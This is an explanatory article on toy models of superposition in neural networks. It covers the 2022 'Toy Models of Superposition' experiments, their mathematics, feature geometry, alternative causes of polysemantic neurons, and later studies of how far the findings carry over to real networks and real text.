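# Do toy models of neural networks represent what real networks do?

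## What is a toy model, and what would make it a valid one?

In research on artificial neural networks, a toy model is a very small network that researchers train on synthetic data to study one mechanism by itself. Toy models are common in interpretability, the field that examines the internal parts of a trained network to try to explain how it produces its outputs. A single mechanism is hard to isolate in a large language model because so many parts are doing so many things at once. It is easier to isolate in a network with a few dozen neurons and an artificial task, but what researchers learn there may be true only of the small network.

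Much of this work concerns superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built networks to demonstrate superposition, and believed theirs was the first unambiguous demonstration. They were interested partly because superposition makes it hard to list every feature in a network, and a complete list would help people predict what the network will not do.

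### Neurons, layers and features

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. In toy models that function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −1 and no bias. For inputs 3 and 4, the total is 2·3 − 4 = 2, so the neuron outputs 2. For inputs 1 and 4, the total is −2, so it outputs 0.

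The neurons in a network are arranged in layers. A layer's outputs are the coordinates of a point in its activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. For example, if a layer has two neurons and they output 2 and 0, its point is (2, 0). A layer of 512 neurons has a 512-dimensional activation space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the activations are the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

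h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here h is the list of activations, f₁ is the value of the first feature, and w₁ is its direction. If the French feature has the direction (1, 0) and the dog feature has the direction (0, 1), a French sentence about a dog gives h = (1, 1).

A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. Features whose directions are at right angles do not affect each other's readings. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1, a feature with the value 1 adds 0.1 to the other's reading. This unwanted effect is called interference. A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another, so a layer with m dimensions that represents more than m features always has some interference.

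The damage is small when features are sparse, that is, zero on most inputs. Elhage and colleagues used themselves as an example. A language model may store information about them, but their names presumably make up far fewer than one in a million of the word fragments it processes. Sparse features are rarely nonzero on the same input. If two independent features each have a probability p = 0.05 of being nonzero, both are nonzero on one input in 400.

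Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The usual loss in toy models is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between outputs and targets. If the targets are 1 and 0 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0.1, the loss is (0.04 + 0.01)/2 = 0.025. Because the differences are squared, an error of 0.2 adds four times as much to the loss as an error of 0.1.

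Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have a residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds its output to. If the stream holds (1, 0) and a layer outputs (0, 2), the next layer reads (1, 2). *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that layers write features into small subspaces of the stream, and later layers read them from there.

### Why researchers build small networks

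Nobody has a list of a large model's true features to check an interpretation against, and researchers don't even agree on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues discussed several definitions and tentatively used the idea that a feature is something a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron. In a toy model, the features are known because the researcher generates the data and each coordinate of the synthetic input is a feature by construction.

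A toy model is also small enough for a researcher to inspect completely. One of the 2022 models compresses 20 features into 5 dimensions and is trained to recover them. It has 100 weights and 20 biases, and a single picture can show how each pair of features overlaps. By contrast, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has roughly 307,000 neurons. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions an attempt to have GPT-4 describe them. The short descriptions captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 percent of the total.

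Small networks also take little compute to retrain. For one set of experiments, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at every setting, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. They could change the sparsity of the features while keeping everything else fixed, which no one can do with English text.

The drawback is that the data builds in the researcher's assumptions. In the 2022 experiments, each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The paper describes the uniform distribution as an arbitrary choice and says that others would have been just as natural.

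### Three questions about validity

A toy model can be valid in three senses. The first is presence, which means that the small network contains the phenomenon its makers wanted to study. The second is explanation, which means that their account of how the network works is correct. The third is transfer, which means that the finding carries over to large networks trained on real data. Each needs different evidence, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

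Suppose a researcher wants to know how networks compare quantities. She trains a network to return the larger of two numbers, a and b. The network has two ReLU neurons and a direct connection from the inputs to the output. Its error falls almost to zero, but she then notices that a was the larger number in every training example. The network has learned to copy a without comparing it to b, so the model fails on presence despite its low error.

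She repairs the data and trains again. The new network returns the larger number whichever of the two it is, also for pairs that were not in the training data, so this time the phenomenon is there. Her explanation is that the network starts from b and adds the amount by which a exceeds it:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

As arithmetic this is right for every pair of numbers. To find out whether it describes the network, she switches off the neuron that computes ReLU(a − b) and enters a = 5 and b = 3. Her explanation predicts an output of 3, and the network returns 4. The weights in fact implement a different formula:

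max(a, b) = ½(a + b) + ½ReLU(a − b) + ½ReLU(b − a)

This one is also right for every pair, and it leaves 4 when the first neuron is off. The model passes on presence, but her explanation is wrong. No test on ordinary inputs could have revealed the error, because the two formulas agree on all of them.

Even the corrected formula may not apply to a language model, which receives numbers as pieces of text and might compare their lengths first and then their digits from the left. In that case, the formula would correctly explain how the toy network compares numbers but not how the larger model does.

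The presence of superposition can be defined fairly exactly. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition with two conditions: the feature directions overlap, and a single decoder (a procedure for reading the features back from the activations) recovers each feature to within a stated tolerance. If the recoverable features outnumber the dimensions, the layer holds more features than it could if their directions were all at right angles. Anyone can check this in a toy model, because the directions are columns of a weight matrix. A low loss is weaker evidence. As the survey recounts, Braun and colleagues' 2025 compressed computation model seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, until later work traced its advantage to an unintended term in the training targets.

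Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. The lowest requires only that some decoder predict the feature better than a guess that ignores the activations. The next two require that the decoder meet a stated tolerance or that a method recover the directions themselves. Stronger claims are tested by changing the network. Replacing its activations with a reconstruction should preserve its behavior, and altering a single feature should change the behavior along the claimed pathway. The highest level requires the account to predict the results of changes it was not fitted to, as in the test with the silenced neuron. Meeting one level does not guarantee meeting the others. For example, a feature may be perfectly readable from a layer but play no part in what the network does next.

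Tests this demanding are also possible outside toy models, at least for one mechanism at a time. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. For one of their seven lines of evidence, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original.

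Transfer is the hardest of the three to settle, because the feature directions in a large network are not known in advance. A researcher has to guess which properties of the input the network represents and estimate their directions before applying the definition of superposition. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They thought superposition would probably carry over, along with the resulting mix of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. They were much less sure about the geometric patterns in their models and the way these formed during training. Their best evidence that the models were useful was agreement with what others had observed of polysemantic neurons in real networks. The strength of that evidence depends on what else can produce such neurons.

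### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 has one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimized to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate elements, so Olah and colleagues concluded that it was not picking up something that cats and cars share. They suggested that the neuron is polysemantic because of superposition.

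Polysemanticity is thus an observation about neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. Superposition implies polysemantic neurons. When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, so some neurons must respond to more than one feature.

The reverse inference, from polysemantic neurons to superposition, fails, as a two-neuron example from Shi and colleagues shows. One feature has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), so each has its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes each neuron change with both features, so it looks polysemantic. But there are still only two features in two dimensions, and their directions are still at right angles, so they don't interfere. Rotating them back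 recovers the original arrangement exactly.

A layer of ReLU neurons is less likely to settle into such an arrangement. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own axes special and encourages features to line up with them during training. (The residual stream has no such axes, so it makes little sense to talk about its individual neurons.) But features don't always line up with neurons, even in a ReLU layer. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports that polysemantic neurons can form even when there are enough neurons for all the features. This happens when the random initial weights assign two features to the same neuron and training then strengthens the overlap. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a similar result in small networks trained on absolute values and logical ANDs, where networks wide enough to reach zero loss still ended up with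 polysemantic neurons.

Sometimes the task itself calls for mixing. The same essay describes a four-neuron network trained to multiply two numbers, which approximates the identity

xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²]

The network has four neurons and only two inputs, x and y. Its neurons respond to combinations of the inputs, so someone who varied one input at a time would still judge them polysemantic. A network might also use the size of an activation to distinguish concepts, with a small value standing for a cat and a large one for a dog. One neuron would then represent both, and neither would have its own direction.

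Some apparent polysemanticity may come from how researchers measure it. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about both rivers and money could be responding to the word itself, and *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that existing measures had not controlled for this. Judging neurons by the examples that activate them most can also mislead. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent-looking patterns among such examples about as often for random directions as for trained neurons.

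Superposition is still a plausible cause. The essay's author thinks it probably accounts for a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models, and admits to having no clear demonstration of the alternatives there. Several alternatives also fit the cat-and-car neuron poorly, because they involve features that are correlated or that the task combines. But according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. The agreement Elhage and colleagues reported therefore shows that their models are compatible with real networks, but is far from showing that real networks work the same way.

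The cause matters for interpreting a network. If the network has no more features than neurons, and the features just point in different directions from the neurons, a suitable rotation would give each feature its own axis. Under superposition no such rotation exists, because there are more features than axes. Much of the older research on disentangling representations assumes few underlying variables, usually far fewer than the network has dimensions, so it applies only to the first, easier case.

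## How does the 2022 toy model of superposition work?

Elhage and colleagues imagined a large network with a separate neuron for every feature, then asked whether a much smaller layer could store and reconstruct that network's activations.

### The data, the network and the loss

Each input is a list of n feature values, x₁ to xₙ. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The feature probability p is 1 − S, so at S = 0.95, p is 0.05 and each feature is nonzero on one input in twenty. The features are independent, except in a few experiments on correlated features.

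Each feature also has an importance, I, because some features help with a task more than others. For example, a floppy-ear feature is very useful to a network that tells dog breeds apart. In one experiment the importance of feature i is 0.7 to the power i, so each feature matters 70 percent as much as the one before it.

The network multiplies the input by a matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n:

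h = Wx

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, written Wᵢ, so h is the same sum of scaled directions as before. To read the features back, the network uses the same matrix turned on its side, Wᵀ, and adds a bias to each output. The linear version stops there, and the other version applies a ReLU:

Linear: x′ = WᵀWx + b

ReLU output: x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The model therefore reads back feature i by taking the dot product of h with Wᵢ. Using the same matrix for both steps makes clear which direction corresponds to each feature.

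The loss is the squared error, weighted by importance and summed over features and inputs:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

After training, the length of Wᵢ is about 1 if the network represents feature i and about 0 if the network has dropped it.

### Why the linear network gains nothing from superposition

With 20 features and 5 dimensions, the linear network represented the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other fifteen, no matter how sparse the data was. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active, but it represented more than five features as they became sparser. The less important features began to overlap first, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and at high sparsity every feature overlapped with others. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

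The linear network is limited because m activations can preserve only m independent directions of variation in the input. The best it can do is keep the m directions that matter most to the loss, much as principal component analysis does. Elhage and colleagues adapted a formula from earlier work on linear networks that splits the loss into two parts:

L ∼ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

Here ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of Wᵢ. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap.

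If a network has a single dimension for two features of importance 1, setting W = [1, 0] keeps the first feature and drops the second. The first sum is then 1 and the second sum is 0, for a total of 1. Setting W = [1, −1] keeps both features at full length, so the first sum is 0, but the features interfere with each other, which makes the second sum 2. Shrinking both weights to about 0.71 in magnitude lowers the total to 1, the same as dropping a feature. With a linear readout and squared error, representing more features than there are dimensions is never worthwhile.

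### What the output ReLU changes

Now suppose exactly one feature is active. All the others should read zero, and any interference makes their readings wrong. A ReLU corrects half of these mistakes for free, because it replaces a negative reading with zero, which is the right answer. If the active feature has the value 1, the loss becomes

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

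With W = [1, −1] and no bias, both sums are now zero. The interference of −1 that spoiled the linear solution costs nothing.

Positive interference still causes errors, but a negative bias can cancel it when it is small. If two directions have a dot product of 0.1, a bias of −0.1 keeps the inactive feature's output at zero. The same bias also lowers that feature's output when it is active, so the trained networks lengthen its direction vector slightly to compensate.

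The case of one active feature matters because it is common in sparse data. With two features and p = 0.05, exactly one is active on 9.5 percent of inputs, and both are active on 0.25 percent. Inputs with no active features add nothing to the loss unless a bias is positive.

This argument is more complicated when there are many features. If there are 400 features and p is 0.05, an average of 20 are active at once, so an input with a single active feature is very rare. But active features interfere with each other only if they overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that in trained networks each feature often overlaps with only a few others, which makes it less likely that several sources of interference add up.

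### Two features in one dimension

The trade-off is easiest to see with two features of importance 1 and a single dimension. The calculation below uses only the definitions above and does not come from the paper.

The network can drop the second feature by using W = [1, 0]. It then rebuilds the first feature perfectly, and its output for the second is a constant, set by the bias. The best constant is the feature's mean, p/2, which makes the loss equal to the feature's variance. The square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so x₂² averages p/3, and

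loss from dropping one = p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

Alternatively, the network can store the two features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. The activation is then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). For x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0, the network correctly outputs 0.7 and 0. For x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.4, it correctly outputs 0 and 0.4.

The outputs are wrong only when both features are active. For x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4, h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0. Both are off by 0.4, the smaller of the two values, and the same holds for any other pair of values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. There are two errors of this size, and both features are active with probability p², so

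loss from storing both = p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

Storing both features gives a lower loss than dropping one when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, or when p is below 4/7 (about 0.57). At p = 0.05, the loss is 0.00083 for storing both and 0.0160 for dropping one, which is about 19 times as high. If both features are always active, dropping one gives the lower loss, at 0.083 compared with 0.333 for storing both.

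Sparsity favors superposition because, when p is small, halving it roughly halves the loss from dropping a feature but cuts the loss from storing both to a quarter.

The nonlinear readout is essential here. At p = 0.05, the ReLU outputs account for about 97 percent of each feature's variance, and the share approaches 100 percent as p approaches zero. Shi and colleagues note that, for the same two features in one dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

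### Phase changes

In the example, the best solution switches from W = [1, −1] to W = [1, 0] as p rises past 4/7. Elhage and colleagues call such a switch a phase change, by analogy with water turning to ice. The two solutions have the same loss at that point, so the lowest achievable loss doesn't jump, but its slope drops abruptly from 0.38 to 0.05.

"Toy Models of Superposition" mapped these switches between solutions by varying sparsity and the importance of the second feature, which ranged from a tenth to ten times that of the first. For each combination, the paper compared three solutions: keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both as opposites. It also trained networks at each combination to see which solution they learned. The trained networks fell into three regions that resembled those calculated from the comparison, and superposition appeared only when the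 features were sparse enough.

Superposition is less likely to be worthwhile when features differ in importance. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold in the arithmetic above falls from p = 0.57 to p = 0.16. This is because dropping the less important feature adds little to the loss, while storing it makes the reconstruction of the more important one worse. A second map, for three features in two dimensions, also showed sharp boundaries.

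The switches are less abrupt than this comparison suggests, because the weights can take values between the three solutions. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind reported an exact formula for the loss of a model with two features, one dimension and no biases. He found that the best weights sometimes move smoothly from one solution toward another, which explains a blurry area on the map where the three regions meet.

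McGrath also found a solution that the original comparison missed. When both features are common and important, the best weights can be W ≈ [0.71, 0.71]. Both outputs then equal the average of the two features, so the features can't be distinguished. If the features are equally important, the loss is p/3 − p²/4 even without a bias. Dropping one feature gives the same loss with the best bias for that feature, but p/3 without a bias.

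In another comment, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the maps look quite different with other activation functions. Sachan, McGrath and two researchers at OpenAI had each repeated some of the main experiments using new code written from a draft of the paper. Superposition in the toy model was therefore well confirmed from the start, but where it begins depends on details such as the activation function.

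*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) followed the change in a much larger version of the network. It used 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active at a time, and varied the number of dimensions. In networks with few dimensions, the features split into a group with directions of substantial length and a group with almost none, although nothing in the data distinguished the features. As the number of dimensions increased, the fraction of features in the first group rose smoothly until the network represented them all, but each feature was still either represented or not.

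Guo and colleagues explain this with the same comparison as in the two-feature example. Their formula for the cost of a dropped feature reduces to p/3 − p²/4 when active values lie evenly between 0 and 1. The cost of a represented feature grows roughly with p² and shrinks as dimensions are added. Representing everything becomes worthwhile at a width of about

m* ∼ E log(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the right-hand side is about 265, but the formula leaves out a constant factor. A similar expression appears in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements. There it gives the number of measurements needed.

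### Dimensionality and polytopes

Elhage and colleagues studied how features share dimensions by training networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, at many levels of sparsity. They first estimated the number of represented features by adding up the squared lengths of all the directions, since each represented feature contributes about 1. Dividing 30 by this number gives the average number of dimensions per feature.

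They expected the average to fall steadily as the features became sparser, but it stayed near 1/2 over a wide range. In that range, the features formed opposite pairs, with two features to each dimension, as in the solution W = [1, −1]. This arrangement is so stable partly because at most 2m directions fit into m dimensions without some pair having a positive dot product. Opposite pairs therefore hold as many features as possible without any positive interference, and negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active.

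For individual features, the paper defines dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is the direction Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature i. The denominator counts how many features share its direction, including feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1/1 = 1. In an opposite pair, each feature has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. A dropped feature has 0.

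The values clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction belonged to a particular shape, with the feature directions as its corners:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism looks like a cube with its top face twisted by 45 degrees. In the first three shapes, every pair of directions has a negative dot product. In a pentagon, each direction has a dot product of −0.81 with the two directions farthest from it and 0.31 with its two neighbors. The ReLU removes negative interference, but a negative bias is needed to remove positive interference. A pentagon packs features more tightly than opposite pairs do, but it creates some positive interference.

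Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how to place electrons on a sphere to minimize their energy. The two problems are mathematically similar. If every represented feature has a direction of length 1 and there are no biases, the loss on inputs with one active feature depends only on how the directions are spread over a sphere. Moving the directions apart lowers this loss, as moving electrons apart lowers their energy, although the formulas are different.

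The shapes in a 30-dimensional layer have only one, two or three dimensions because the network divides the layer's space into smaller subspaces at right angles to one another and puts a separate shape in each. Features in different subspaces don't interfere with one another. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in one plane and an opposite pair along the remaining axis. Each feature in the triangle then has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each feature in the pair has 1/2, whereas all five would have 3/5 if they shared the space equally.

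*Spectral Superposition* (2026) derives this division mathematically. It assumes that the dimensionalities of all the features add up to the number of dimensions, as they nearly do in trained networks. It proves that the features must then fall into groups that occupy separate subspaces, with each group spread evenly over its own. The proof shows what efficient packing looks like, but it relies on the observation that training packs features efficiently.

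The shapes are less regular when the features differ. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features in two dimensions and p = 0.05, which gives a regular pentagon, and then changed how often one feature was active. The other directions moved away from that feature when it was active more often and towards it when it was active less often. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it, and the remaining four features formed two opposite pairs.

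These networks often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements during training, so the researchers trained several and kept the one with the lowest loss. They also used the failed runs to measure the loss of each arrangement on both sides of the point where the best arrangement changed. The two loss curves crossed at that point.

Features also jumped between arrangements during training. In one network that ended up with only opposite pairs, the dimensionalities of some features changed suddenly, and the loss dropped at the same moments. The researchers therefore suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many small jumps.

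Overlapping directions also made the networks easier to attack. Many features interfere slightly with any given one, so an attacker can change its reading by changing them all slightly at once. With each attack limited to a tenth of the typical size of an input, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers were reluctant to say how much superposition explains attacks on real networks, since there are also good explanations that don't involve it.

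Elhage and colleagues wrote that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was at least partly peculiar to the toy model. In later checks, added to the online version of the paper, two of them found that the shapes often came out more cleanly when more features had to share the available dimensions and when training ran longer. Guo and colleagues associate the shapes with cases where there are few active features and few dimensions. When there are many of each, they treat the overlaps as random noise, which predicts the loss of their trained networks well. Large language models are probably closer to the case with many of each.

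### A hidden layer that avoids its own nonlinearity

The hidden activations in the models so far are not neurons, because no ReLU acts on them. The whole hidden space can be rotated without changing any output. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer as well:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

With 10 features and 5 neurons, the result depended on sparsity. When p was at least 0.5, each neuron represented one feature. At lower values, some neurons represented several features while others still represented only one. When p was 0.04 or less, each feature had its own pair of neurons, which was possible because five neurons form ten pairs.

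For each picture, the researchers trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest loss. They reported that typical solutions were often similar, but that the best ones had a clearer structure. This selection suits the question of which weights minimize the loss. It is less informative about what a single training run produces, and developers of large models can't train a thousand copies and keep the best.

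*Toy Models of Superposition* reports a more serious problem with its model. The model's task is to return the input unchanged, and the hidden ReLU only makes this harder. When the hidden neurons had a bias, training made all the biases positive. A large enough positive bias makes a neuron behave as if it had no ReLU. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum lies between −1 and 1, a bias of 5 keeps the total positive, so the ReLU passes it on unchanged and the next layer can subtract the 5.

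Removing the bias did not solve the problem when there were many features, because the network could build a substitute for it by averaging over them. For example, the sum of 1,000 features with p = 0.05 averages 25 and usually stays between 17 and 33. A neuron that receives this sum on top of its other inputs will almost always be positive.

The authors called this a significant mark against the model. It shows that a network can contain ReLU neurons and do well on its task without using their nonlinearity. To study how a network computes with its neurons, a researcher needs a task that requires the nonlinearity.

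### Computing absolute values

For their last model, Elhage and colleagues chose the absolute value, which removes the minus sign from a negative number. Active features now lie between −1 and 1, and the target for each is |x|. The input and output weights are separate:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Two ReLU neurons can compute one absolute value exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). At x = −0.3, the first neuron outputs 0, the second outputs 0.3, and their sum is 0.3. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution, with two neurons for each feature.

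The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to compute only 20 absolute values this way. The importance of feature i was 0.8 to the power i. When p was 1 or 0.3, each neuron was used for a single feature. At 0.1, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 0.03, a small number were highly polysemantic and were used for features of low importance. At 0.001, all of them were highly polysemantic.

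The researchers concluded that a network can compute with features in superposition. Their evidence was mainly the weights, which showed neurons working on several features at once. They couldn't measure the benefit from the loss, because making features sparser also changes the task. Importance also declines steeply across the 100 features. The first 20 carry about 99 percent of the total, so a network that computed only those would already avoid most of the possible loss.

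Many neurons in networks of intermediate sparsity had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Someone who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would think it responded to one feature, though its weaker activations would come from a mix of features. Researchers had described similar neurons in language models, and Elhage and colleagues found the resemblance encouraging but only suggestive.

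"Toy Models of Superposition" also examines one network with a small amount of superposition to find out how two features, a and b, share a neuron. The obvious design gives the neuron input weights of 1 for a and −1 for b, and output weights of 1 for both. When a is positive and b is zero, the neuron outputs a, which is correct for the first output but adds an error of size a to the second. Likewise, when b is negative and a is zero, the neuron adds an error of size |b| to the first output.

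The trained network used unequal weights instead. In the authors' illustration, the input weights are 2 for a and −½ for b, and the output weights are ½ for a and 2 for b. Both features still get the right answer when they are active alone:

| Active input | Neuron's output | Contribution to the output for a | Contribution to the output for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 (correct) | 1.6 (should be 0) |
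| b = −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 (should be 0) | 0.4 (correct) |

With equal weights, a and b would each cause an error of 0.4 in the other. Now the error that b causes in a is only 0.1, but the error that a causes in b is four times larger than before. A second neuron removes this larger error. It activates when a is positive and pushes the output for b far below zero, which the output ReLU turns into the correct answer of 0. The drawback is that the network can't recover b when a is active at the same time, but this is rare in sparse data.

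Elhage and colleagues called this the asymmetric superposition motif. It explained most of what the shared neurons did, but not all the weights. They believed the remaining weights acted as small biases under certain conditions. They left open whether the absolute value is typical of what networks can compute in superposition or a special case.

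## Do its results hold when the data are more realistic?

Most of the 2022 experiments relied on four assumptions about the data: the features were independent, all features were equally sparse, the supply of new training inputs was unlimited, and each feature was a single number that needed only one direction. Ordinary text meets none of these assumptions. "Christmas" often appears near "December", a few words are far more common than the rest, every dataset is finite, and the days of the week form a cycle, which takes two coordinates to draw.

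### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues tried two kinds of dependence between features. In a correlated set, the features are either all zero or all nonzero on a given input, much as fur, ears and eyes appear together in pictures of animals, but their nonzero values are independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is nonzero at a time.

The trained networks put correlated features at right angles when there was room. With less room, they placed the features side by side, so that the interference was positive, and with even less, they merged them into a single direction. Anticorrelated features tended to interfere negatively, which a ReLU can correct.

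In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, opposite directions had the lower loss when the features were sparse and independent. Correlation can reverse this. Suppose the two features are always active together, with probability p. Opposite directions, W = [1, −1], then give wrong outputs every time the features are active, and the loss is p/3. Merging the features with W = [0.71, 0.71] reduces the loss to p/12.

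Sparsity has the opposite effect. In one experiment with three pairs of correlated features, the network arranged very sparse features in a hexagon, with each pair side by side. As the features became more common, each pair merged, until the network did the same thing as principal component analysis. In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the features within each set stayed nearly at right angles and mostly overlapped with features in the other set. If real networks do this too, a researcher could ignore superposition when studying inputs that activate only one set.

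### Words from Wikipedia

The researchers had designed those pairs and sets by hand. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, took their correlations from real text. Their features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common words such as prepositions. Each of the about 1.6 million training inputs covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has a 1 for every one of these words that appears in them and a 0 for the rest. The network is the ReLU output model from 2022, so the features are still known exactly.

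The output for word i is

ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise. The sum is the interference from other words. If the words were independent, it would carry no information about word i and could only cause errors. If they are correlated, the other words are evidence about word i.

For example, suppose two words always appear together and share one dimension, with weights of 0.71 each. When they appear, each adds 0.5 to its own output and 0.5 to the other's, so both outputs are 1, which is correct. Without the interference, they would be 0.5. Prieto and colleagues show that a linear network can produce correct outputs in this way for any number of features if the data vary in no more directions than the network has dimensions. Text meets this condition only approximately, so some of the interference helps and some causes errors.

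Relying on correlations also takes smaller weights. In the example, the squared weights add up to 1, while those for two separate directions of length 1 would add up to 2. In general, this sum is about the number of represented features when a network has to filter out interference, but only the number of dimensions when it relies entirely on correlations. Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps shrinking the weights, therefore favors relying on correlations.

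The first test of this used 12 synthetic features with circular correlations, like those among the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network did. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, as in the 2022 work. With twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension, so the features no longer formed a circle.

The networks trained on Wikipedia had a similar range of solutions. With 200 dimensions, words clustered into groups with related meanings, such as verbs, names and sports, which would not be expected if the features were independent. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay.

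The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. January appears more often with December and February than with August, and principal component analysis of the raw word data gives the same circle without any network. Although the months' directions overlapped, a linear decoder recovered 98 percent of their variance. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, which was impossible for the two independent features in one dimension.

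The network's handling of "Christmas" combines the two mechanisms. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its output was about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81 percent of the test passages that contained it, words such as "December" brought the output closer to 1. When these words appeared without "Christmas", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal. But the network reconstructs "Christmas" poorly in an unusual context.

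A word's sensible position on such a map is weak evidence that the network has stored it, because words for which the network recovered less than 30 percent of the variance also formed meaningful clusters. The network placed these words near related ones but kept too little information to determine when they were present.

### How close is this to a language model?

Prieto and colleagues trained a small transformer with a 768-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 16,000 words, and it also developed clusters and a circle of months. But its task was to list the words that had appeared so far, which is closer to the toy task than to predicting the next word. With a second text collection, OpenWebText, they again found clusters and a circle, this time for the days of the week. They did not measure any existing language model, but they pointed out that their clusters and circles resemble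 those that other researchers had found in language models.

The balance between the two mechanisms also depends on how the researchers divided the text into inputs. When they put more text into each input, the correlations became stronger and a linear decoder could recover more of the network's output. No passage length obviously matches what a language model stores at one position.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) supply some of the missing evidence. They studied word embeddings, lists of numbers that a simple model learns from how often pairs of words appear near each other. They proved that if how often two months' names appear near each other depends only on the time between the months, the months' coordinates are sine and cosine waves over the calendar. The slowest pair of waves places the months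 on a circle. The predicted shapes matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

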